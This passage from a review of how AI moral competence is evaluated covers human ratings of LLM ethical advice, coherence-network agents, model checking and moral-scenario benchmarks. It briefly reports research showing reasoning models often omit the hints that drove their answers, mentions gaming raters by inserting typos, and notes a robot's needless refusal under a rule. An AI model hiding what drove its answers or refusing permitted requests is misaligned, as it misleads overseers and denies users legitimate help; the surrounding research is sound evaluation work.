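The preference for the computer was consistent across people but modest. Each participant's score for a quality could run from −10, if they chose the computer in every pair, to +10, if they always chose the human. They could also answer "no preference". The mean was −2.96 for intelligence and −1.17 for virtue, so the average participant chose the computer as more virtuous only about one more time than they chose the human. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect for overall quality (r = −0.64), but this statistic mostly reflects how many people leaned towards the computer and how consistently they did so, rather than the size of their preference.

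GPT-4 failed the identification test. Participants picked out GPT-4's passage between 58% and 82% of the time, depending on the scenario, and 80% of them were right in more than half the pairs. When asked how the passages differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

GPT-4 gave only ten answers, one to each scenario. Adding raters makes the estimate for these ten pairs more precise but does little to establish whether the result extends to other passages. Aharoni and colleagues recommend sampling several answers to the same question and varying its wording.

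### A professional ethicist as the rival

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a language model with an expert ethicist, a harder standard to meet than undergraduates. In their first study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The participants judged the model's explanations more morally correct and more trustworthy.

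The second study compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred participants rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the column as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out two weaknesses in this research. Some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model could have learned from Appiah's own replies. The raters were laypeople, who might miss a subtle moral error.

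Meincke and colleagues therefore used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, and showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 members of a panel of academics and clergy. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, so any advantage for Appiah in the sample as a whole was probably small.

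Other participants saw both replies and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's reply 57% of the time. The share was 59.6% among the people recruited online, 51.3% among the business students and 55.5% among the experts.

Only 11 experts made these choices, and the result is very uncertain. The confidence interval for how often experts chose GPT-4's advice runs from about 34% to 75%. Meincke and colleagues write that experts found the model's advice as valuable as the columnist's, but the data are also consistent with a strong preference for either one. The experiment measured usefulness, and advice can be useful to the person who asks but unfair to someone else.

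### Who people think is speaking

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups to study how knowledge of the source affects choices.

| What participants saw | Share who preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both replies, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both replies, without their sources | 46.3% |

The second and third groups saw the same replies, so the labels caused the gap of about seven percentage points between them. The larger drop after the first group is harder to interpret, because the question changed. The first group saw only the dilemma and said which kind of adviser they would prefer, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. A person might sensibly want a human adviser, who can be held responsible, and still think the computer wrote the more useful reply.

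People also react to an answer's source when they have only guessed it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two models in the GPT-3.5 family, both already old when the study appeared. Another 153 people then judged whether a human or a machine had written each answer and whether they agreed with it. The judges earned a small bonus for each correct identification.

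The judges identified the source of an answer 64% of the time when the machine was the earlier model and 71% when it was the later one. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as the footbridge case, they agreed more with the machines' answers than with the humans'. But they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, even when that belief was wrong.

Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. It may be one, but the same people gave both judgements about the same answers, so those who found an answer cold or wrong may instead have concluded from this that a machine wrote it. Meincke and colleagues' experiment labelled answers at random, so it is better evidence that beliefs about the source change people's preferences.

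Garcia and colleagues also found that length, typing errors and first-person pronouns affected guesses about the source, but were not themselves associated with agreement. Participants tended to disagree with answers that used the language of costs and benefits, possibly because they expected a machine to reason that way. A builder could therefore try to raise an agent's ratings by adding spelling mistakes and avoiding mention of numbers of lives, without changing any of its decisions.

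### Moral quality, persuasion and style

People may rate an answer highly because it is morally good, convincing or well written. These qualities often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, emphasizes style, as its title indicates. Aharoni and colleagues had already acknowledged that word choice and length might have influenced their participants, and that style and content are hard to separate because people judge a writer's meaning partly from the wording.

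Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to follow, and online participants still preferred its replies to his. This suggests that style does not fully explain the preference, although providing one sample does not guarantee that the two sets of replies were equally clear or warm.

A more decisive experiment would vary the content and the style independently. Researchers could take sound advice and advice with a deliberate moral error, such as overlooking a person who would be harmed, and write each in a plain and a polished version. Suppose that the average ratings out of seven came out like this:

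| Advice | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| With a moral error | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Polished writing raises a rating by a full point, while moral soundness raises it by only half a point. These raters notice the error when the style is the same. But if one system gave the polished, faulty advice and another gave the plain, sound advice, they would rate the faulty advice half a point higher, so an experiment that compared only those two systems would rank the morally worse one first.

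Persuasion has to be measured differently, because people are not always aware of what changed their minds. InfoRob's participants reported afterwards how much they had re-evaluated their views. Researchers could instead record each person's opinion before and after the conversation, and have the robot argue for a well-supported claim with some people and a false one with others. If both groups' opinions shifted equally towards the robot's claim, its persuasiveness would not depend on whether it was right.

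A study of InfoRob could compare two versions with the same open-minded manner, one that uses only valid arguments and one that also appeals to authority and majority opinion. Participants would rate how honest and respectful each robot was, before and after an explanation of which arguments were invalid. If a robot's ratings fell sharply after the explanation, its earlier ratings would have depended partly on participants not noticing the invalid arguments.

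## Inspecting and verifying the reasoning

Many of the rules, facts and goals in a cognitive architecture are explicit, so a researcher can trace which of them led to an action. This seems to make the architecture well suited to showing why a system acted, which people's ratings cannot do.

Hajdas presents this traceability as a major advantage over machine learning in fields such as law, medicine and government, where people need clear accountability for decisions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) similarly argues that if an agent can give its reasons when asked, users can gradually convince themselves that it reasons competently. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) adds that when a plan breaks a norm, people need to know which ethical principle justified it, as well as the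 agent's goals.

None of the evaluations that Hajdas lists measured whether anyone understood an agent better because of its architecture. Even a detailed record of the reasoning can be hard to read, and it may leave out important steps. DIARC's logs can show that the planner rejected an order because the robot was in a washroom, but not why the place recogniser classed a particular laser scan as a washroom. CLARION's implicit processes include neural networks, whose learned weights are much harder to interpret than rules.

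An agent's spoken explanation can also differ from its log. InfoRob picks its persuasive technique at random. If a designer had it say "I mentioned the experts because you trust them", that explanation would be false, even though the log would correctly record a random choice.

### How a Cogent agent decides

The study in Hajdas's review that relied on visual inspection is *A Cognitive Architecture for Verifiable System Ethics via Explainable Autonomy* (Yilmaz and Sivaraj, 2019). It uses the Cogent platform, which Sivaraj and Yilmaz also describe in a journal article, *Cogent* (2019). A Cogent agent decides by finding the combination of beliefs, goals and actions that fits together best.

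Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, give this idea of fit an exact definition. The program must accept or reject each element, such as a goal or an action. Two elements that support each other have a positive constraint, which is satisfied if the program accepts both or rejects both. Two that conflict have a negative constraint, which is satisfied if it accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the best solution is the one with the highest

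W = sum of the weights of all satisfied constraints

Yilmaz and Sivaraj built one utilitarian and one deontological agent for a case in which a drone strike may kill civilians but would have a large overall benefit. The small network below, with invented weights, shows how two such agents can reach different decisions. The program accepts or rejects each of four elements and always accepts a fifth, called "priority". The links to the priority element set the importance of each moral consideration.

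| Constraint | Utilitarian weight | Deontological weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Launch" supports "prevent the attack" | 3 | 3 |
| "Hold fire" supports "spare civilians" | 3 | 3 |
| "Launch" conflicts with "hold fire" | 4 | 4 |
| Priority of "prevent the attack" | 5 | 1 |
| Priority of "spare civilians" | 1 | 5 |

No solution satisfies all five constraints, because accepting both moral considerations would require the agent to both launch and hold fire. The best solution breaks only the constraint with the lowest weight. The utilitarian agent therefore rejects "spare civilians" and launches, which gives a W of 15. Holding fire and rejecting "prevent the attack" would give 11. For the deontological agent, the two scores are reversed, so it holds fire.

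But a weighted duty is not an absolute prohibition. Suppose the enemy attack would be much worse, and the programmer raises both weights attached to preventing it to 6. The deontological agent now launches the strike, because breaking the link between "hold fire" and "spare civilians" loses the least weight. It still accepts "spare civilians", so a display of its accepted elements would show both the duty and the strike that violates it.

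With four undecided elements, a program can check all 16 solutions. With 100 there are more than 10³⁰, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Cogent therefore uses a network in which elements repeatedly raise or lower one another's activation. Guarini (2003), in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, sets out the usual rule, given here with a misprint in its second line corrected:

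aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(1 − aⱼ(t)) if netⱼ > 0

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) + 1) otherwise

Here aⱼ is the activation of element *j*, from −1 (rejected) to 1 (accepted), and θ is the decay rate. The input, netⱼ, is the sum of the other elements' activations, each multiplied by the weight of its link to *j*. If an element starts at 0 and receives a steady input of 0.3, with θ = 0.05, its activation rises to 0.30, then 0.495, and levels off near 0.86. In a full network the inputs change too, and the updates repeat until the activations stop changing. The result is usually a good solution but not always the best one.

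### What inspection can miss

Cogent displays the network on screen. Hajdas reports that Yilmaz and Sivaraj watched the reasoning on this display during a simulation to debug and evaluate their agents. They concluded that developers could express an agent's behaviour intuitively and observe its reasoning effectively. They also acknowledged that testing autonomous systems was still at an early stage.

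This kind of inspection can reveal serious mistakes. If a programmer had accidentally made "spare civilians" support the strike, anyone looking at the link would have seen the problem. But Hajdas describes no criterion for failing an agent, so the outcome depended on what the viewer noticed.

Poorly chosen weights are harder to spot. Guarini points out that people could agree on the right answers to past moral disputes and still not know what the weights should be, because different weights can give the same answers to old cases and different answers to new ones. For example, a second utilitarian agent might give sparing civilians a priority of 2.5 instead of 1. Both agents would launch in the original case, where preventing the attack has a priority of 5. If the attack were smaller and preventing it had a priority of 2, the first agent would still launch but the second would hold fire.

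In a reply titled *Commentary on Guarini*, Bailey (2003) notes that this problem affects scientific networks as well as moral ones. Bailey also raises the concern that setting the weights is itself an ethical judgement, which someone has to make before the network can calculate anything. An inspector can confirm that a duty has a weight of 5, but needs some other basis for deciding whether that weight is right.

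The agent's decision can also depend on how the programmer divides up the considerations. Guarini objects that splitting one principle into several would wrongly increase the support for a conclusion. Bailey answers that the theory only compares solutions for the same set of elements, so it need not treat a larger set as more coherent. But splitting an element can still change the decision. Suppose preventing the attack has a weight of 2 and sparing civilians 1.5, so the agent launches. If the programmer replaces "spare civilians" with "spare adults" and "spare children", each with the same links and weights as the original, launching now breaks two constraints with a total weight of 3, while holding fire breaks one with a weight of 2, so the agent holds fire.

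Large networks are also harder to inspect. Guarini argues that people cannot work out the overall coherence of many beliefs in their heads, so they cannot use it to argue that one moral view is better than another. Bailey suggests that a belief might be justified even if the person who holds it cannot tell that it is. That may be a good defence of coherence as a theory of justification, but it does not help an inspector, who must be able to check the result.

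### Proving that an agent follows its rules

Visual inspection covers only the runs that somebody watches. In model checking, a form of formal verification, a program explores every state that a mathematical model of the agent can reach. It either proves that a stated property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* describes a design that suits this method. A control system handles fast, low-level reactions, while a separate "rational agent" makes the high-level choices using explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Researchers can then verify those choices without modelling every motor movement.

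Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield applied model checking to a "consequence engine" like the one in Winfield's rescue robot, in which safety and ethical rules select among actions by their predicted outcomes. The researchers wanted to verify that the engine really does choose the most ethical option, as those rules define it. In simplified form, the property is:

□(the engine selects a → no available action b has a less harmful predicted outcome than a)

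The symbol □ means "at every point in every possible run". The model represents the decision-making program and the predictions it might receive, not the whole physical robot.

Unlike ordinary testing, a model checker tries every combination of predictions, including rare ties that a tester might overlook. If the robot has four possible actions, and each could leave a person safe, bruised or in the hole, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. If each action also has three possible outcomes for the robot, the number rises to 6,561, and a second person raises it to 531,441. This rapid growth limits how much detail a model can include.

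The proof depends on several assumptions about the world:

- The predictions are correct.
- The list of actions includes the best one available.
- The robot can carry out the action that the engine selects.

If the engine wrongly predicts that a person will stop before the hole, it may do nothing and let the person fall in. Its choice would still satisfy the property, which refers only to predicted outcomes.

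The property also concerns only one choice at a time, so it does not rule out the kind of wavering that made Winfield's rescuer fail. To do that, researchers would have to prove a property of the whole run, such as that the robot always completes a rescue it has begun. That proof would need further assumptions about how fast everyone moves.

Dennis and colleagues also used probabilistic model checking, which estimates how likely a violation is instead of requiring that it never happen. The estimate's accuracy depends on the probabilities that researchers put into the model.

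A proof that an agent meets its specification cannot show that the specification is morally right, even if all the proof's assumptions hold. Researchers could prove that the utilitarian and deontological drone agents both always follow their weights, even though only one of them launches the strike.

Model checking can still help people find faults in a specification. They can check it against a broader requirement, for example that an unmanned aircraft never chooses a dangerous action when it has a safe alternative. They can also check it against legal rules, or against cases whose right answer they have already agreed on. For instance, checking that a robot can always deliver a fire warning would expose the needless refusal that DIARC's washroom norm might cause, but only if somebody thinks to include that check.

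### Three tests of an explanation

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people what they think of them. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), for example, a study of agents that reason with beliefs, desires and intentions, participants rate whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether they trust the system. One questionnaire item states that the system can hypnotise mice with its eyes, presumably to check that participants are reading carefully.

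These ratings measure how well people feel they understand the system. A false explanation could score highly if it were clear and plausible, so researchers also need tests that compare an explanation with the agent's behaviour.

One test is whether explanations help people predict what the agent will do in new cases. Researchers could show one group the drone agent's decisions with explanations and another group the decisions alone, then ask both to predict its decisions in 20 new cases. If the first group gets 18 right and the second 13, the explanations probably helped. The new cases have to be balanced across the agent's possible decisions, or people could score just as well by always predicting "launch".

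Another test is to change the rule that the explanation cites and see whether the action changes. In the original drone network, the deontological agent holds fire because of its duty to spare civilians. If a researcher reduces the priority of that duty from 5 to 0, the agent launches, which confirms that the duty was why it held fire. The utilitarian agent launches with or without this edit.

An agent may have two sufficient reasons for an action, so an explanation that cites one of them can be true even if removing that reason leaves the action unchanged. Suppose a robot refuses to photograph a patient because the patient has not consented and because hospital policy forbids it. The robot would still refuse if a researcher deleted only one of these rules, so the researcher would have to delete each rule separately and then both together.

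A final test of an explanation is to disable a whole component. Cogent can represent reasoning by analogy, so the explanation for a decision might be that the drone case resembles an earlier strike. Researchers could disable the analogy mechanism and check whether support for the decision falls as the explanation implies. They should also disable a part the explanation does not mention. If that affects the decision just as much, the agent may simply be sensitive to any damage.

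Explicit rules make these tests easy, because a researcher can delete one rule and rerun the program with everything else unchanged. Being able to experiment this way may be a more important advantage than the readability of the display, and it is much easier to demonstrate.

### The stated reasons of language models

A language model can fluently justify a moral verdict, but the justification is more generated text, not a record of the computation behind the verdict. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

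Studies of moral competence have largely neglected the link between a model's justifications and its verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models on ethics. Of these, 33 asked for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether the justifications grounded the verdicts. Nearly all of those 27 relied on human judgement, which can reward a persuasive justification whether or not it reflects how the model reached its verdict.

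Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same considerations as equally binding in similar cases. If a model cites a promise as the reason a nurse should keep a secret, its advice should be open to change when there was no promise. If it gives the same advice anyway, with a new reason each time, its stated reasons probably don't show what drives its answers.

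*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) directly tests faithfulness. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions tested knowledge rather than moral judgement, so these rates may not apply to moral advice from current systems.

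The method would transfer easily to moral questions. Researchers could ask whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake, and state in half the prompts that the user is the colleague's friend. Suppose the model recommends reporting in 80 of 100 answers without this remark and in 40 of 100 with it. If its justifications mention only patient safety and fairness, they omit a factor that strongly affected the advice.

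Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning before it answers, for example by cutting the text short or inserting an error. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably did not depend much on the written steps. This resembles deleting a rule from Cogent, but the result is harder to interpret because an edit to the text can affect many processes in the model.

Researchers may be able to combine the two approaches. In one line of research, several language models accurately reconstructed simple coherence networks from text, using a single prompt. A conventional program could then calculate the decision, and an inspector could check each step. But the language model would still have chosen the elements and links, so researchers would need to test whether irrelevant details, such as the user's friendship with the nurse's colleague, had influenced those choices.

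## Scenario benchmarks and the abilities they leave untested

A scenario benchmark is a fixed set of written situations with a question about each, an answer format and a scoring method. Because every system is given the same cases, researchers can compare a program built on Soar with one built on LIDA, a language model or a ten-line script.

Architecture researchers have good reason to want a benchmark, because without one nobody can say whether the care robot chooses better than the campus robot. A benchmark also replaces a few hand-picked runs with enough cases to estimate how often a system answers correctly. For example, a system that answers 150 of 200 sampled cases correctly scores 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

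Scenario benchmarks have been used almost entirely on language models, which can read the cases as written. There is a serious dispute in that work about what the benchmarks measure.

### What 69 papers asked of language models

Snoswell and colleagues searched three academic search services between March and July 2025, and used two AI research tools to find more papers. Two people screened the results, with help from language models. They kept work from 2020 onwards that tested language models on moral judgement or reasoning, and left out pure theory. They then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Of the final 69 papers, 34 date from 2024 and only two from 2020.

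| Feature of the test | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Artificial dilemmas, such as trolley problems | 37 | 54% |
| Staged everyday situations | 24 | 35% |
| Cases from real sources | 14 | 20% |
| Whether the model weighs the relevant features | 23 | 33% |
| Whether the model seeks missing information | 3 | 4% |

The paper counts for the three kinds of case add up to more than 69 because some papers use more than one kind. The smallest dataset has eight vignettes in medical ethics, and the largest has over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. The largest dataset's size allows a very precise estimate of how a model handles trolley problems, but it gives no information about how the model handles a patient who refuses treatment.

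The low figure for missing information is probably due to the test format. Most tests allow one reply to one text, so a model cannot ask a question and use the answer. These tests also do not penalize a model that always gives a verdict, however little information it has.

The survey's main objection is that whoever writes a dilemma has already decided which facts matter and put them in the text. Snoswell and colleagues call this "moral packaging" and found it in every paper except possibly one. It leaves little chance to test moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which facts of a situation matter morally without being told. The 23 papers that looked at relevant features mostly tested the easier task of weighing features that the writer had already selected.

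### One conflict, written in two ways

An invented three-sentence dilemma, set in a care home, shows how much a scenario's writer does for the agent being tested. A resident has asked the staff not to tell her daughter about her falls. Last night she fell again. Her daughter phones to ask how she is, and the home's software must decide whether to mention the fall.

The same events might reach the software as a log of 600 entries, including these:

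| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 May, 16:20 | Care note, room 12: would rather family weren't bothered with mishaps |
| 20 May, 02:14 | Room 12: bed empty |
| 20 May, 02:15 | Room 12: weight on floor mat for 11 minutes |
| 20 May, 07:50 | Room 12: breakfast half eaten |
| 20 May, 08:05 | Rooms 8 to 14: laundry collected |
| 20 May, 09:30 | Room 12: declined walk, "a bit stiff" |
| 20 May, 10:10 | Phone call: daughter of room 12 asks if her mother slept well |

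No log entry contains the word "fall", so the software has to infer one from the bed and the floor mat, connect it with a note from 17 days earlier, and recognise that an ordinary question about sleep now raises a confidentiality problem. The short dilemma also omits a more urgent matter. The resident is stiff and has left half her breakfast, and nobody appears to have examined her for an injury. A system could give an excellent answer to the three-sentence version and still fail to recognise from the log that she might have a cracked hip.

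Researchers could score the software by asking several people to mark the relevant entries in the log. Suppose they mark six, and the software flags eight entries, four of them correctly. Its recall, the share of relevant entries that it found, is 4/6, or 67%. Its precision, the share of flagged entries that are relevant, is 4/8, or 50%. Researchers need both figures because a program that flags all 600 entries has perfect recall but a precision of 1%.

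Architecture experiments usually have the same fault in a stronger form. An encoder might reduce the care-home case to three symbolic facts: the resident requested privacy about falls, she fell, and her daughter is asking. Each fact matches a condition in one of the program's rules, so the program has nothing irrelevant to ignore, whereas even a short story contains some surplus words. MoralDM likewise received facts taken from a researcher's simplified retelling.

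That is a missed opportunity, because these architectures are supposed to explain attention and memory. In standard versions of ACT-R, the items in mind share a fixed total weight equally. Suppose the total is 1 and the daughter's call has an association of strength 2 with the request for privacy. With two items in mind, the call adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the activation of the memory of that request. With ten, it adds only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the simulated carer is more likely to forget the request. ACT-R therefore predicts that busy scenes make moral oversights more likely, but an experiment with three facts cannot test this prediction.

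### Finding the relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure moral sensitivity directly. They asked six language models to list the morally relevant features of each case, assign them weights totalling 100, give a reason why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement, and identify what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published datasets. Twenty-two people recruited online answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each vignette. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

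The second experiment used 12 new cases, this time with the relevant features mixed in among irrelevant details. To create the cases, the researchers started from unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to pick the best results. They also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 new raters made the comparisons.

The analysis gives each system a coefficient, β, with the ordinary human answers fixed at 0. The estimated chance that raters prefer a system's answer to the human one is

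1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For the task of identifying relevant features, the coefficients translate into these chances:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
| o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |

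No model did reliably worse than people on any of the five tasks with the published cases. With the new cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. The models still matched people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal" and conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate moral competence.

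The reversal is real for some models but modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell furthest, would still win about four comparisons in ten. The cause of the reversal is uncertain because several things changed between the experiments. The new cases included irrelevant details, used less moral language and could not have appeared in training data. The stories, the raters and the people who supplied the human answers were also different. A cleaner design would give the same models each story with and without the irrelevant details.

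The raters are another weak point. They did not reliably prefer the philosophers' answers to those of ordinary people on any task. Philosophers may be no better at noticing what matters, or the raters may have been unable to see the difference. On average, 73% of raters agreed with the majority about which answer was better, but with about nine raters per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of about 64%.

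### Adding noise to a thousand cases

Later studies also tested irrelevant details, but with far more cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) placed short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. When one action was clearly right, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose it, by an average of 30 percentage points. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help. However, most of the models were small, and the largest, GPT-4.1, shifted less.

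Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used some of the same stories in MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 generated cases. The benchmark's other kinds of noise are irrelevant details within the case and an unrelated conversation before it. The researchers didn't want to use human raters, who are expensive and may secretly use AI, or a language model as judge, which would need the ability being tested. They therefore tested only whether a model lists the same morally relevant features with and without the noise.

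To compare two lists, a program converts each feature into a vector of 4,096 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The program gives each feature in one list the score of its closest match in the other, then averages these scores. The eight main models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Answers to unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers concluded that the content stayed largely the same. A much weaker model fell to the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect when the content changes severely.

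The measure may not detect a single serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the care-home case without noise. With noise, nine of them have close matches at 0.88, but the request for privacy has disappeared, and its nearest match scores only 0.60. The average is still 0.85, near the top of the eight models' range, even though the missing feature might be the only one that mattered to the moral decision.

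The researchers acknowledge that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but does not prove it. A model that listed "honesty, harm, fairness" for every case would be perfectly stable. They also acknowledge that the changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences too subtle for the measure to detect.

The MORPH-1K result therefore weakens the pessimistic conclusion of 2025, but it does not settle whether models can pick out morally relevant features in logs. Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that sensitivity in textual vignettes "basically seems solved", but adds that the test may not be demanding enough. A prompt that asks for morally relevant features also reveals that there are some to find. Lazar suggests using real logs of AI agents in which something morally important is known to have happened, and checking whether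 a model monitoring the log picks it out.

### Marking the reasoning

Scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict is another way to learn more from a scenario. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu, Michael Lee and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria for judging answers to them. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria. In about 59% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it must act on its own.

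Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. An answer satisfies a positive criterion by including what it describes and a negative one by leaving it out. The printed formula does not quite fit the scale in the text, which runs from 0 to 100, but the description amounts to

score = 100 × (total size of the weights satisfied) / (total size of all the weights)

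Suppose the care-home case has four criteria. An answer should recognise the resident's wish for privacy (+3), consider whether she is injured (+2) and propose a practical next step (+2), and it should not recommend lying to the daughter (−3). An answer that meets every criterion except the one about injury scores 100 × 8/10 = 80.

An empty answer would score 30, because it recommends no lies. Negative criteria are rarer in the real benchmark, so an empty answer there would score about 10, based on the frequencies the paper reports. That score is a useful baseline for the results. Credit for omissions may also help explain why the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 48% of those for logical reasoning, since leaving something out is easier than working out how two duties interact.

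Longer answers also tend to score higher. In several model families, the smaller models did better than the larger ones, perhaps because they wrote out more of their intermediate steps, so the researchers added a length-adjusted score. A language model judges whether an answer satisfies each criterion.

In one check of the criteria, experts wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words that argued for opposite conclusions on 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the criteria did not favour either side. But even these answers fell far short of full marks, which makes a model's middling score hard to interpret.

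*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the benchmark made models look worse than they are. The experts had written lists of criteria, whereas the models had written free-form analyses. When Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria, weighted by importance. The same models' free-form analyses had scored 68 to 72 on the same 100 cases. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about generality. Rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by an average of 18 points.

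Their reanalysis is hard to interpret. Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered 86% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its free answers scored 54 against Gemini's 72. It is unclear from these figures whether Mistral has nearly all the relevant knowledge that Gemini has but cannot organise it, or whether a long list of sensible-sounding criteria covers most of an expert's list whoever writes it.

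This is a dispute about construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Listing considerations, finding them in a log and weighing them in a clear argument are different abilities, and a model's rank can depend on which of them a benchmark requires. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* likewise observes that each benchmark in the field defines moral competence in its own way, so their conclusions differ.

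*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has learned how thoughtful answers sound may perform well without competence, which the roadmap calls the facsimile problem. The other two challenges it describes are that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and that a system used worldwide will serve people with different moral views.

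Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. For the care-home software, an adversarial test might surround the privacy note with irrelevant remarks about laundry and check whether the software still takes the note into account. A confirmatory test might delete the note and check whether the software becomes more likely to mention the fall. Passing both would be better evidence of competence than many sensible judgments on unaltered cases.

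### Wording and familiar cases

The score on a written case can change with how the case is worded or whether the system has seen it before, even if the system's moral ability stays the same.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the effect of wording on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of four models' verdicts. That is within the range of 4% to 13% in which the models disagreed with themselves on the unaltered text. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

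A change of viewpoint can be morally relevant, since a narrator who asks "am I at fault?" reveals some doubt. Rearranging the instructions is a weaker reason for a model to change its verdict. When the researchers varied the position of the instructions, or whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, two versions agreed only 67.6% of the time. The rate for ordinary posts may be higher, because the test sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", which was especially unstable. Still, a benchmark that uses one set of instructions partly measures the effect of those instructions. Twelve models performed poorly on RIET Lab's test of applying moral principles, and RIET Lab similarly attributes much of this to the answer format and the framing of the task.

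Rewording a scenario does not affect a program that receives it as symbols, but encoding it differently can change the program's verdict, as the footbridge case showed. Researchers could measure this effect by asking five people to encode the same 40 cases independently and counting the cases in which the verdict differs between encoders.

Familiar cases are a problem because language models train on public text, which may include the benchmark and discussions of its answers. A high score can then reflect memory. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their published vignettes. *MoReBench* keeps half of its scenarios private to guard against it, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 to reduce the overlap with training data.

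An architecture such as Soar is not trained on internet text, but its programmers can read a public benchmark and revise the program until it passes. Comparing scores on old cases and new ones of similar difficulty can expose the problem, both in these architectures and in systems that are trained on internet text. A fall from 90% on the old cases to 70% on the new ones would suggest that much of the original score came from familiarity with the benchmark.

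### What a controlled scenario can isolate

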